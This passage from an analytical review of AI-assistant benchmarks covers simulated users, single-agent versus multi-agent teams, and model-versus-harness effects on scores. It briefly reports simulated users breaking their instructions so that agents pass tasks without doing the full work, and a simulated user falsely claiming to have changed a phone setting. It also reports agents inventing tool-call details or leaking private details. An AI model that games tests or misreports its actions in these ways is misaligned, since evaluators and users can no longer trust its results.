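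Asking can matter a lot when a wrong guess would do real harm. In one session, the marketer needed a public apology after an incident. GPT-5.4 asked for the approved explanation and compensation instead of making them up, and got full marks on both measures. But the proactivity formula doesn't penalize bad guesses. An assistant that correctly anticipates three requirements and also acts on two imaginary ones gets the same proactivity score as one that acts only on the three real ones. The checklist may catch the extra actions, but only if its writer thought of them.

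GPT-5.4 was also the simulated user and one of the graders, which could have favoured it. In an audit of 120 runs, human experts disagreed with 2.7% of the checklist verdicts and 1.5% of the labels for hidden intents, and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with fewer. These results make serious bias in the grading less likely.

### What earlier sessions contribute

To measure the value of memory, π-Bench removed the earlier sessions from groups of linked tasks and ran only the last task in each group. Proactivity fell from 78.5 to 64.9 for GPT-5.4, from 64.8 to 59.7 for MiniMax M2.7 and from 61.9 to 52.1 for DeepSeek V3.2, an average of 9.5 points. Completeness fell by only 2.5 points on average.

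Memory therefore spared the user some repetition but made little difference to the finished work. This is partly because the rules have the simulated user supply whatever the assistant has forgotten. A real user might not notice that the meal plan has no backup meals until the canteen is closed. Without these reminders, forgetting would probably lower completeness more.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

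All three benchmarks use a language model to play the user, and there is good evidence that such simulated users are unrealistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users.

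The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. People also complained more directly when things went wrong. An agent that has practised only on courteous customers who give their order number in the first message may struggle with someone who types "need to return something".

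Simulators don't always make a task easier, though. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, which they set by running each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user. With people in the United States as users, the same agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed all five times, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed three times out of five.

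Some of that pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because five failures in a row on a task are often just bad luck. Luck affects the average less. The average was 50% in simulation, because of how the tasks were chosen, and 45.2% with people, so the overall gap was smaller than the gaps on particular tasks.

Success rates also varied between groups of users, which the average doesn't show. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, respectively. A benchmark with one simulated user would miss these gaps, which are a serious fault in a personal assistant.

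Human role-players aren't a perfect standard either. They were paid to follow a script, and if one forgot part of it, the agent failed the task. Someone who really wants a refund is less likely to forget to ask for it.

A simulated user can also break the benchmark's rules. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the model playing the user. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the simulated user had broken its instructions, most often by volunteering information before the agent asked for it. These violations barely changed the success rate, but in successful runs they saved the agent about one tool call on average, so it passed without doing all the work the task was meant to test.

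### How the benchmark makers respond

Barres and colleagues argue that a simulated user makes fewer mistakes when its surroundings limit what it can do, for example when it has to check a simulated phone instead of inventing the phone's condition. Their reviewers found user errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in retail and 47% in airline. These errors made the task impossible in 6%, 12% and 13% of conversations, respectively.

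Jain and Sandhu's results suggest the opposite. On average, their seven simulated users followed every instruction in about 55% of telecom runs, compared with 82% in retail and 78% in airline. The studies used different models and standards, and Jain and Sandhu's standard is strict because one early disclosure fails the whole run. A simulated phone can't stop a user from disclosing something too soon. It also doesn't always stop a user from making things up. One user said it was turning off airplane mode but never did. The design probably helps, but it hasn't made the telecom user reliable.

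Sierra has also made the simulated users in the τ-bench series more difficult. In its voice tests, simulated callers have accents, interrupt and phone from noisy places. Voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks under these conditions, compared with 31% to 51% with clear audio and no interruptions. The test is therefore more demanding, but the results don't show that the simulated callers behave like real ones.

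π-Bench acknowledges that simulated users are a limitation, but argues that long tests with real people are expensive and hard to repeat or scale. That is a reasonable defence of using simulators, but it doesn't make their results accurate. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) also describes live human testing as prohibitively expensive, and provides a dataset of human-AI conversations for measuring how realistic a simulator is.

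Better instructions alone may not make simulators behave like people. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people, some of its habits became more human, but its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons of assistants, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Neither their own human study nor Seshadri and colleagues' study can show whether it does, because each used only one agent. The evidence that simulators distort scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they rank assistants incorrectly.

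## Do several agents finish more tasks than one?

A fair comparison gives one agent and a team of agents the same model, tools, tasks and token budget, so that only the division of work differs, and counts the tasks each finishes. Auto-SLURP's results don't allow this comparison, because Shen and Shen used a manager and specialists in every framework and never gave the whole job to a single agent.

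The token budget matters because extra computation can raise a score by itself. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and a reliable checker can pick out a correct answer. Three independent attempts will include at least one correct answer about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). A team of three agents that uses the same number of tokens and scores 80% does better than one agent trying once, but worse than one agent trying three times.

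The instructions should match too. If each specialist gets a page of advice about its own job, the single agent should get all the pages. Otherwise the team might finish more tasks because of the advice.

### What a team could gain or lose

A team of agents allows shorter contexts, parallel work and fewer tools for each agent, and it can also keep conflicting instructions apart by giving each agent rules that suit its work. Qi and colleagues point out in their survey that different jobs can place conflicting demands on a single agent. For example, an agent should hesitate before paying for a flight but not before opening another page of search results.

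A single agent can also do some things in parallel by sending several tool calls at once. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Gaia2* with agents on a simulated phone. Parallel calls could save time and tokens, but they didn't raise scores.

However, a handover can lose an important detail, such as the user's nut allergy when a supervisor sends a restaurant agent the request "somewhere nice on Friday". The supervisor can also pick the wrong specialist, as LangGraph's manager did with the traffic question.

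Messages between agents also take time, and some ways of sending them are slower than others. In *ProtocolBench*, Du, Su and colleagues (2026) changed only the messaging protocol and kept the model, the prompts and the arrangement of agents fixed. Depending on the protocol, a coordinator and four workers took between 40 and 55 minutes to process the same 1,000 entries.

### Ten travel agents against one

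The clearest result in favour of teams comes from *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), in which Amazon Web Services (AWS) tested its own multi-agent system. The benchmark, known as MACS, has 30 scenarios each for travel, mortgages and software development. In one travel scenario, a user needs a return flight from Denver to Rochester, Minnesota, a hotel room there for the week, and an estimate of the total cost against a budget of $2,500.

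The travel team has a supervisor and nine specialists, including a flight agent, a hotel agent and a budget agent. The supervisor can message several of them at once. For comparison, Shu and colleagues gave one agent all the specialists' tools. Every agent used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Area | One agent, scenarios finished | Team, scenarios finished | One agent, seconds per turn | Team, seconds per turn |
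|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 60% | 90% | 14 | 31 |
| Mortgages | 80% | 90% | 9 | 24 |
| Software | 53% | 90% | 53 | 169 |

The team of agents finished nine more travel scenarios and eleven more software scenarios than the single agent, which is very unlikely to be luck. Its lead on mortgages was only three scenarios, which could be luck. (The abstract's gain of "up to 70%" is the relative increase from 53% to 90%.) But users waited two to three times as long for each of the team's replies.

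Shu and colleagues report that the single agent more often chose the wrong tool or made up the details of a call. Having too many tools could explain this in the travel scenarios, which involve 52, but is a less likely explanation in the software scenarios, which involve only four and where the single agent did worst. The software team had separate agents for testing and reviewing code, so it may have done better because it checked its work more. A single agent told to test and review its work might have done as well. Shu and colleagues don't report giving the single agent and the team the same number of tokens, and the team's much longer waits suggest that it used more.

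The grading could also have favoured the team. GPT-4o judges each scenario against a list of statements that must all be true, for example that the assistant searched for flights before booking one. Shu and colleagues wrote the statements for the team and then reworded them for the single agent, changing "flight agent books tickets" to "travel agent books tickets", so some may suit a single agent badly. But the team also led by 100% to 67% in both travel and software on the statements about what the user could see, so the wording probably explains little of the gap.

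People who judged 90 conversations without seeing the statements agreed with the automatic verdict in 87% to 97% of cases, depending on the area. All of those conversations came from teams, so the check doesn't show whether the automatic verdicts were equally reliable for the single agent. A language model simulated the tools' results, so there was also no real booking to inspect.

Shu and colleagues measured how much handovers between agents can hurt a team's performance. The software supervisor originally had to retype code to pass it from one specialist to another. When it could instead send a short label, which the system replaced with the original code, the team's success rate rose from 73% to 90% and the supervisor's messages became 30% shorter. The size of that gain is uncertain because the experiment used only 30 scenarios, but programs should handle work like copying long text exactly.

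Shu and colleagues also avoided some of the delay by using a fast classifier to send simple messages straight to a specialist, without involving the supervisor. The classifier took about a third of a second and was right at least 90% of the time.

### Four kinds of team, six kinds of work

AWS tested one kind of team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four:

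- Independent: three agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator divides the work among three agents and checks what comes back.
- Decentralised: three agents discuss the task over several rounds and try to agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message each other.

They ran these designs with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The best match for a personal assistant is WorkBench, the simulated office. The table gives average success rates across the models:

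| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research companies | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts across websites | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Use a command line | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
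| SWE-bench Verified | Fix software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Make items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Teams did far better than a single agent at researching companies, far worse at Minecraft, and about the same on most of the other benchmarks. Across all benchmarks and team designs, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%. The "best team" column slightly overstates how well teams did, because it uses the best of four designs, chosen after the results were known.

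On WorkBench, the decentralised team scored 3.5 points higher than the single agent. Each design had 900 runs (100 tasks with each of nine models), so that gap is only about one and a half standard errors. The centralised and hybrid teams both scored slightly below the single agent. For office tasks like these, there is no good evidence that a team helps, and a team whose agents never compare their work probably does worse than a single agent.

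Kim and colleagues also give two different WorkBench success rates for the hybrid team, about 62% in their main results and 21% in a later discussion. They describe the grading as an exact match between the expected and actual sequences of calls, but WorkBench was designed to compare the final state of its databases. If they did match calls, a team that reached the right result with different calls would have failed.

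The runs help explain the two extremes. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In the centralised team, one agent handled the recipe, another handled the crafting, and a third checked the inventory, which all of them could already see. Only the crafting agent's work was necessary, and the others added messages to read. In the finance tasks, by contrast, one agent could read regulatory news while a second searched company filings and a third looked at operations. None had to wait for another, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

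### Was the budget really equal?

Kim and colleagues say they gave every design the same budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per task, but their other figures seem to conflict with this. The decentralised team succeeded about as often as the single agent overall (47.7% against 46.6%), but its success per 1,000 tokens was only about a third as high. Both results are possible only if the team used almost three times as many tokens as the single agent.

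The step limits also differed. A single agent could take at most 10 steps. In a decentralised team, each of the three agents could take three steps in each of three rounds, or 27 in all. A centralised team had up to five rounds, so its three agents could take 45 steps in all, not counting the orchestrator's.

If the teams did have more computation, their losses are more reliable evidence than their gains. The Minecraft teams did much worse despite the extra steps. The 28-point gain in finance is harder to interpret, because a single agent with 45 steps might have read more filings and scored closer to the team. Extra steps are unlikely to explain the whole gain, since even the independent team gained about 20 points, but measuring their effect would require a rerun with equal limits.

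### When agents stand in for apps

Gaia2 tests dividing work among agents on tasks much closer to a personal assistant's job. Its simulated phone has twelve apps, including email, messages, a calendar, shopping and cabs, with 101 tools between them. Each simulated user's apps hold 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of content, so an agent can't simply read everything.

The phone also keeps changing while the agent works. In one scenario, the user is meeting a friend, Kaida, to view a property, and the assistant must update the calendar if Kaida suggests another time. In another, the assistant messages the user's colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The clock keeps running while the model processes each step. The benchmark grades each action that changes something, including its timing, against a list of actions a person wrote beforehand.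 It doesn't limit how often the agent can look things up.

In the Agent2Agent mode, the assistant can't use the apps directly and has to message an agent for each one. To find out which city most of the user's friends live in, for example, it must ask the contacts agent. *ARE* (2025), the paper on the software behind Gaia2, describes these agents as part of the environment, not equal partners. The mode therefore tests the assistant for a future in which shops and other services offer agents instead of APIs. A developer free to choose would probably divide the work differently.

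Froger and colleagues used 160 scenarios for this mode, a subset of the 800 in the main benchmark, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the main ones. There is a better comparison in the same results. They also ran those 160 scenarios with one agent and added noise, such as tools that fail at random and spam emails. These scores should understate what one agent can do on a phone that works:

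| Model | One agent, with noise | Agents in place of apps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 18.8% | 18.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.7% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 35.4% | 17.9% |

For Kimi and Claude, working through other agents was about as hard as working with unreliable tools. GPT-5 did only half as well. Delay may be part of the reason, since GPT-5 thinks for a long time and every message to another agent starts more thinking. On the main benchmark's time-sensitive scenarios, it scored 0%, but 34.4% when Froger and colleagues stopped the clock during its thinking. A team of agents in a phone assistant fails if it reaches the right decision too late, such as after a cab should have arrived.

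Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest of the four models, was the only one to gain more than a fraction of a point with the app agents. Froger and colleagues then varied how many apps had agents. As they added more, Llama made fewer faulty tool calls and gained more from repeated attempts, but Claude 4 Sonnet's score for a given number of tokens didn't improve. Comparing scores at the same number of tokens makes this test fairer than most, and the result suggests that a capable model gets little from the extra agents. Froger and colleagues suggest that training may have suited such models to planning on their own, so the overhead of coordination outweighs its benefits.

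Mixed teams of Llama and Claude also attempted the same 160 scenarios. With Claude as either the main agent or the app agents, they finished between 16% and 18%, compared with 8.5% for a team with Llama in every role and 29.3% for one with Claude in every role. A strong main agent therefore can't fully make up for weak app agents, or the reverse. The paper's text and table disagree about which mixed team did better.

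Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams did slightly better with the stronger model in the specialist roles. On BrowseComp-Plus, a weaker Claude model directing stronger ones scored 42%, compared with 37% when a stronger model directed weaker ones. Similar pairs of OpenAI and Google models showed the same pattern, with gaps of only two and five points. Spending the whole budget on the orchestrator may therefore be a mistake.

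### Evidence from a live service

Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, uses a team of agents to handle customer service in its app. A lead agent talks to the customer and calls on subagents for jobs such as making phone calls or interpreting photos. The lead agent can keep talking to the customer while a subagent works, and it decides whether and when to use the result.

The company's method for testing teams of agents covers much of what a good end-to-end test needs. It requires a sandbox with databases, simulated users and business rules. The tester checks whether the team solved the customer's problem and met expectations at key points along the way, and also considers cost, speed and security.

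Meituan's published results are less informative than its method. After it added the agents that make phone calls, the average of its scores for passing on correct information, following the calling procedure and understanding the user rose from 57 to 80. But the assistant gained a new ability as well as new agents, and one agent with a phone tool might have improved just as much. The company also reports a 25.51% improvement on "User Satisfaction Metric 2" but doesn't define the measure. The assistant's model had gone through several stages of extra training, so the gain can't be credited to the use of several agents alone.

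Live use can still teach a company things a benchmark can't, such as whether a team of agents copes with real customers and changing rules. To find out whether using a team helps, the company could assign some customers to a single agent with the same tools. Meituan has already compared an experimental group with a control group, each with about 13,000 cases, to study a change in how its assistant words replies. The same method would work for comparing one agent with several.

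### Which tasks are worth dividing?

A team of agents helps most on tasks with separate parts that need a lot of reading, such as the finance research. Trip planning is partly like this, because the flight search doesn't depend on the restaurant search, and AWS's travel team did well. Dividing the work hurts performance when each step needs the result of the previous one, as in Minecraft and many everyday requests, including the sunscreen question.

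Part of planning a trip is also hard to divide, because the hotel dates depend on the flight and the total cost has to stay within the traveler's budget. A sensible compromise is to let several agents search and have one agent make the bookings with all the results in its context, but none of these experiments compared that arrangement with a single agent given an equal budget.

Stronger models weaken the case for teams on tasks that one agent can already do. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%, above which extra agents tend to hurt. In their fitted model, the benefit of adding agents depends on

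0.040 − 0.236 × p

where p is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. This is zero when p is 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%.

The turning point could be well above or below 45%, because the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Kim and colleagues call the effect their most robust finding, but the strict test they cite is for a different term in the model, which shows only that tasks easy for one agent are also easier for teams. The term for the effect itself has a p-value of 0.105 on that test, which is weak evidence. WorkBench also doesn't fit the rule neatly, because the decentralised team did slightly better than the single agent even though the single agent was already at 63%.

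The general idea still holds, because a team can improve little on an agent that rarely fails. Kim and colleagues' single agents averaged 62.9% on WorkBench, but Styles and Miller later measured 97.7% for Claude Fable 5. A team could raise that score by at most 2.3 points, and each handover between agents could introduce another mistake, such as emailing the wrong person.

A more capable model doesn't remove the benefit on tasks that it still often fails. Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, all with the same score on a general index of ability:

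| Model | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The two Gemini models each gained 14 points from the best team, while GPT-5.2, which did better alone, gained three. How well a single agent does on the task is therefore a better guide to how much a team will help than its model's general capability. A developer can measure this before building a team, but should first give the single agent the specialists' instructions and a generous step limit.

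## How much of a score is due to the framework and how much to the model?

A developer who has decided between one agent and several still has to choose a model and a framework, the software that runs it. If one assistant finishes 70% of requests and another, with a different model and a different framework, finishes 60%, the ten-point difference could come from the model or the framework.

A crossed design, in which every model runs in every framework on the same tasks, can separate the framework's effect on a score from the model's. The scores fill a grid with a row for each model and a column for each framework, so only the framework changes along a row and only the model changes down a column. Auto-SLURP's scores with 100 requests form a small grid of this kind.

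Several newer studies compare whole harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These products come with prompts and tools that a framework leaves mostly to the developer.

### Three models in three frameworks

*MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three frameworks on three benchmarks. The frameworks were LangGraph, LlamaIndex and smolagents, a minimal library from Hugging Face. The models came from different companies but had similar prices and speeds. In every run, the agents had the same roles, tools, simulated users and step limits, but each framework kept its own system prompts, error handling and way of presenting tools.

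One of the benchmarks was MACS, AWS's test with the travel team. These are the scores on its travel tasks, with partial credit:

| Model | smolagents | LangGraph | LlamaIndex | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.0 | 85.8 | 74.7 | 81.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 68.3 | 59.5 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8 | 60.8 | 71.0 | 63.9 |
| Average | 78.1 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 72.7 |

Haiku scored 30.9 points higher in smolagents than in LlamaIndex, but the best framework depended on the model. Gemini did best in LangGraph, and GPT-5-mini did best in LlamaIndex.

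Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write each score in such a grid as a sum:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the average of the whole grid, α is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, and β is the same for the framework. The interaction, γ, is how much better or worse this pair does than expected from those two averages, and ε is random variation in a single run.

For Haiku in smolagents, μ is 72.7, α is almost zero and β is 5.4, so the score expected from the averages is 78.1. The actual score was 12.3 points higher. Each part's share of the variation is the sum of its squares across all nine cells, divided by the total. On the travel tasks, models account for about 42% of the variation and frameworks for 13%. The other 45% combines interaction and luck. Separating the two would require several runs of each pair, but Emde and colleagues report one score per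 pair.

Wang and colleagues tested five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

Even an error message can cause an interaction between framework and model. In smolagents, an agent has to make a tool call at every step, and GPT-5-mini responded by repeatedly asking the user questions, of which MACS allows five. When it got the error "max turns reached", it reworded its question and repeated the call, up to 23 times. It often used at least ten times as many tokens as the other models. It is less clear how much this hurt its scores, because on the mortgage tasks it did better in smolagents than in the other two frameworks.

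The three benchmarks cover six domains in all. For each domain, Emde and colleagues measured the gap between the best and worst model within each framework and averaged these gaps. They then did the same for frameworks within each model. The average gap was 14.2 points across models and 12.4 across frameworks, so they conclude that the choice of framework matters about as much as the choice of model among comparable models.

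### Gaps that come from luck

Chance alone produces a gap between the best and worst scores, even when the frameworks are equally good. Because this gap is never negative, it doesn't average out to zero. If three equally good frameworks are scored independently, each with a standard error of 5 points, the average gap is about 1.7 standard errors, or 8.5 points. The average gap grows with the number of scores, to about 2.3 standard errors for five and 3.6 for 18.

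Luck alone would produce MASEval's average gap of 12.4 points only if the standard error were about 7.3 points. A pass-or-fail score of 73% on the travel set's 30 tasks would have a standard error of about 8 points. The actual standard error is probably lower, because MACS gives partial credit and every pair attempts the same tasks. Luck therefore probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it.

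Luck also makes the differences across models and across frameworks look more similar in size, because it adds about the same variance to each. Emde and colleagues give average standard deviations of 7.5 points across models and 6.5 across frameworks. If luck has a standard deviation of 6 points, subtracting its variance leaves real differences of roughly √(7.5² − 6²) = 4.5 and √(6.5² − 6²) = 2.5. Models would then matter almost twice as much as frameworks. If luck varied less, the two corrected figures would be closer together.

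Scores also varied more between models than between frameworks in both MACS domains, which are the closest to a personal assistant's work. They varied more between frameworks in only two of the six domains, one measuring resistance to attacks and the other measuring teamwork on research.

### A hundred errands in cluttered folders

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built a much larger grid in *ShellBench*. They grouped more than 10 million requests to personal assistants by similarity and wrote 100 tasks based on the patterns. Each task comes with a folder of realistic clutter, such as emails, receipts, chat logs and saved web pages. An LLM judge grades 90 of the tasks, which have a median of 188 files, and code grades the other ten.

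The judge checks 721 criteria in all, 381 of them about safety. Unlike in EverydayBench, a run passes only if it meets all of its task's criteria.

In one task, the assistant must pick a restaurant for Zainab and three friends that evening and write a short note naming the exact files that settled the budget and timing. The folder holds 180 files. Marlowe Bistro is listed as open on a saved page but is closed for a private party, according to a later email. Baan Thai has a table at 7:15, but at a different branch from the one Zainab asked about. Kesar Kitchen has a confirmed booking for four and has noted the group's allergies.

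Of 846 runs, 828 chose Kesar Kitchen, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name all the required sources. To meet this criterion, a note must name the chat, the calendar, past spending, the booking and the voucher list. The user asked for the files, so a note that names none of them should fail. But a note that names four of the five also fails, even though most people could still use it to have a good dinner. Without this criterion, 87% of the runs would have passed.

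Criteria about naming sources appear in 77 of the 100 tasks, so some of the failures behind a 60% pass rate may be missing sources rather than wrong facts. These criteria could also affect the comparison of harnesses, because a built-in prompt that encourages the model to cite files could raise scores on many tasks without making the assistant better at, for example, choosing restaurants.

### The ShellBench grid

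Koc and colleagues tested 19 models in five harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi. They left out one pair because they couldn't fix which company served the model. Each of the other 94 pairs attempted every task nine times, three times at each of three effort settings, which makes 84,600 attempts. (These figures come from the December revision. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, gives the November results, from 12 models and 53,100 attempts.)

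The table gives the five best models and three others, with the share of attempts that passed:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw | Pi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.3 | 62.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 61.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 61.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 56.6 | 56.8 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 60.6 | 58.8 |
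| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.1 | 63.7 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.6 | 58.7 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 38.1 | 49.4 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 56.0 | 47.4 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 35.4 | 19.6 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 30.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 20.3 | 19.7 | 18.8 |
| Average of 18 models | 42.4 | 42.2 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 44.7 | 43.1 |

Among the 18 models that ran in every harness, the median gap between the best and worst model in a harness was 47.9 points. The median gap between the best and worst harness for a model was 8.3 points. Having 18 models but only five harnesses would tend to make the first gap about 1.6 times as wide as the second, but it was almost six times as wide. If we split the variation as before, we attribute about 94% of it to the model.

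Luck doesn't explain the 8.3 points either. Each pair made 900 attempts, so chance variation between runs gives a standard error of at most 1.7 points if the attempts are independent. The best and worst of five equally good harnesses would then differ by an average of at most about 4 points.

For the five best models, the order reverses, and the median gap is larger across harnesses (9.6 points) than across models (7.9). Koc and colleagues caution that they picked these five by their scores. Picking models this way naturally narrows the gap between them, so the comparison can't show that harnesses matter more for strong models in general.

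The reversal also depends on a single harness. Claude Code was the worst of the five harnesses for all four non-Claude models in this group, while Fable 5.2 did better in it than in three of the other harnesses. Without Claude Code, the median gap across harnesses falls from 9.6 to 3.8 points, and the gap across models is again larger, at 6.3. For these models, the results are mainly a reason to be wary of running another company's model in Claude Code, at least in the version tested.

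In some model-harness pairs, the harness seems to have sometimes stopped the model from delivering anything. Gemini 4 Carbon scored about 54% in both Pi and Claude Code. In each, it failed every criterion in 13% to 14% of attempts, compared with at most 1.3% in the other three harnesses. Koc and colleagues treat failing every criterion as a sign of missing output. Without those attempts, the model passed 62% to 63%, about the same as in the other harnesses. Wang and colleagues similarly found that harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good the answers were.

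### Effort, cost and safety

The effort setting mattered more than the harness for some models. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at its lowest setting and 66.4% at its highest, where it beat every other model. Its scores in the five harnesses differed by only four points. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks fourth in the main table because the table averages the three effort settings.

The best models were also inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least once in three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%, averaged over harnesses and effort settings. Like GPT-4o on τ-bench, it was reliable on some tasks and poor on others. Its result varied between attempts on roughly a quarter of tasks. The judge graded each run only once, so some of this variation may come from the judge rather than the assistant.

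Harnesses differed much more in cost than in score. An attempt with GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $0.60 in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, and OpenClaw's pass rate was three points lower. Choosing a cheaper model cut costs by a larger factor. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged $0.19 per attempt, compared with $1.10 for GPT-6 Astra, and its pass rate was only 1.1 points lower. These estimates use list prices and exclude grading costs.

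Safety depended mostly on the model. Across all attempts, 17.1% failed at least one safety criterion. This rate ranged from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 26.1% for GLM-5.3 Flash, but only from 16.1% to 18.1% across harnesses. Among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% still failed a safety criterion, for instance by including private details in a correct answer.

"Safety" is broad here, and leaving something out can count as a failure. In one task, 76% of attempts failed because the plan didn't properly cover a child's school pickup, though many of those plans may just not have mentioned it. The criteria also don't measure how serious a failure is, so the 17.1% shouldn't be read as a rate of harm.

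### Who graded, and who was graded?

The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested and finished third. Koc and colleagues asked people to grade a sample of its decisions without seeing its verdicts. The graders agreed with the judge on 89.9% of 278 decisions (kappa 0.75). They confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. One wrong fail is enough to fail a run, so the pass rates are probably too low. On safety criteria, the graders confirmed just 10 of 17 fails. That sample is too small to correct the 17.1% figure, but it is a reason to doubt it.

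The published check doesn't show whether the judge was biased toward its own answers or those of other OpenAI models. Such a bias would distort the ranking of models more than that of harnesses, because it would affect a model's scores in all five harnesses in much the same way. This possible bias is another reason not to rank the top three models, whose scores are within 1.1 points of each other.

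There is also a conflict of interest. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and several of his co-authors maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses. OpenClaw came third on average and was the most expensive with GPT-6 Astra, so the results show no obvious favouritism. Outsiders can't fully check the results, because the archived records reproduce the printed scores of only 79 of the 94 pairs, and the study lacks a final list of which runs counted for the other 15.

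Switching harness changes the prompt, the tools and the rest of the software together, and this is the hardest limit to fix. ShellBench can show that GPT-6.1 Sol does worse in Claude Code than in Codex, but not why. To find causes, Wang and colleagues built a small harness in which they could switch off one feature at a time, such as planning or summarising old messages. They found that hiding tools behind a search function, which is meant to save space, could instead use more tokens or reduce accuracy.

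### Evidence from other grids

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general office and software tasks. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harness differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. In Goose, it kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models recovered by reading files through the command line.

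These scores include partial credit. When only complete work counted, the gap was 16.1 points for Qwen and at most 13.5 for the other models. But each combination of model and harness ran only once, so seven equally good harnesses could differ by up to about 7 points on this measure by luck.

*Harness-Bench* also has the best estimate of what a developer gains by matching the harness to the model. Picking the highest-scoring harness for each model rewards luck, so the researchers chose harnesses on one set of tasks and tested the choices on another. Compared with using one good harness for every model, matching raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points but barely changed the average score.

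The interaction between framework and model can be far larger on difficult command-line work. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave five models 63 such tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and 19 in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in Pi. A leaderboard that used only one harness would have a different winner depending on which it used. Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, so a command that never finishes can block a run, but GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits.

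OpenHands, by contrast, stops a run after repeated identical failures. It stopped 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 kept sending the same incomplete edit. In at least one case, this safeguard stopped Kimi after it had already finished its design, and the same design passed in two other harnesses.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) covers nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On one web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in a harness called Browser-Use and OpenAI models in one called SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use and GPT-5 in SeeAct had almost the same accuracy, but the first cost $1,577 and the second $171. Because both the model and the harness differed, this comparison doesn't show how much of the ninefold difference in cost came from the harness.

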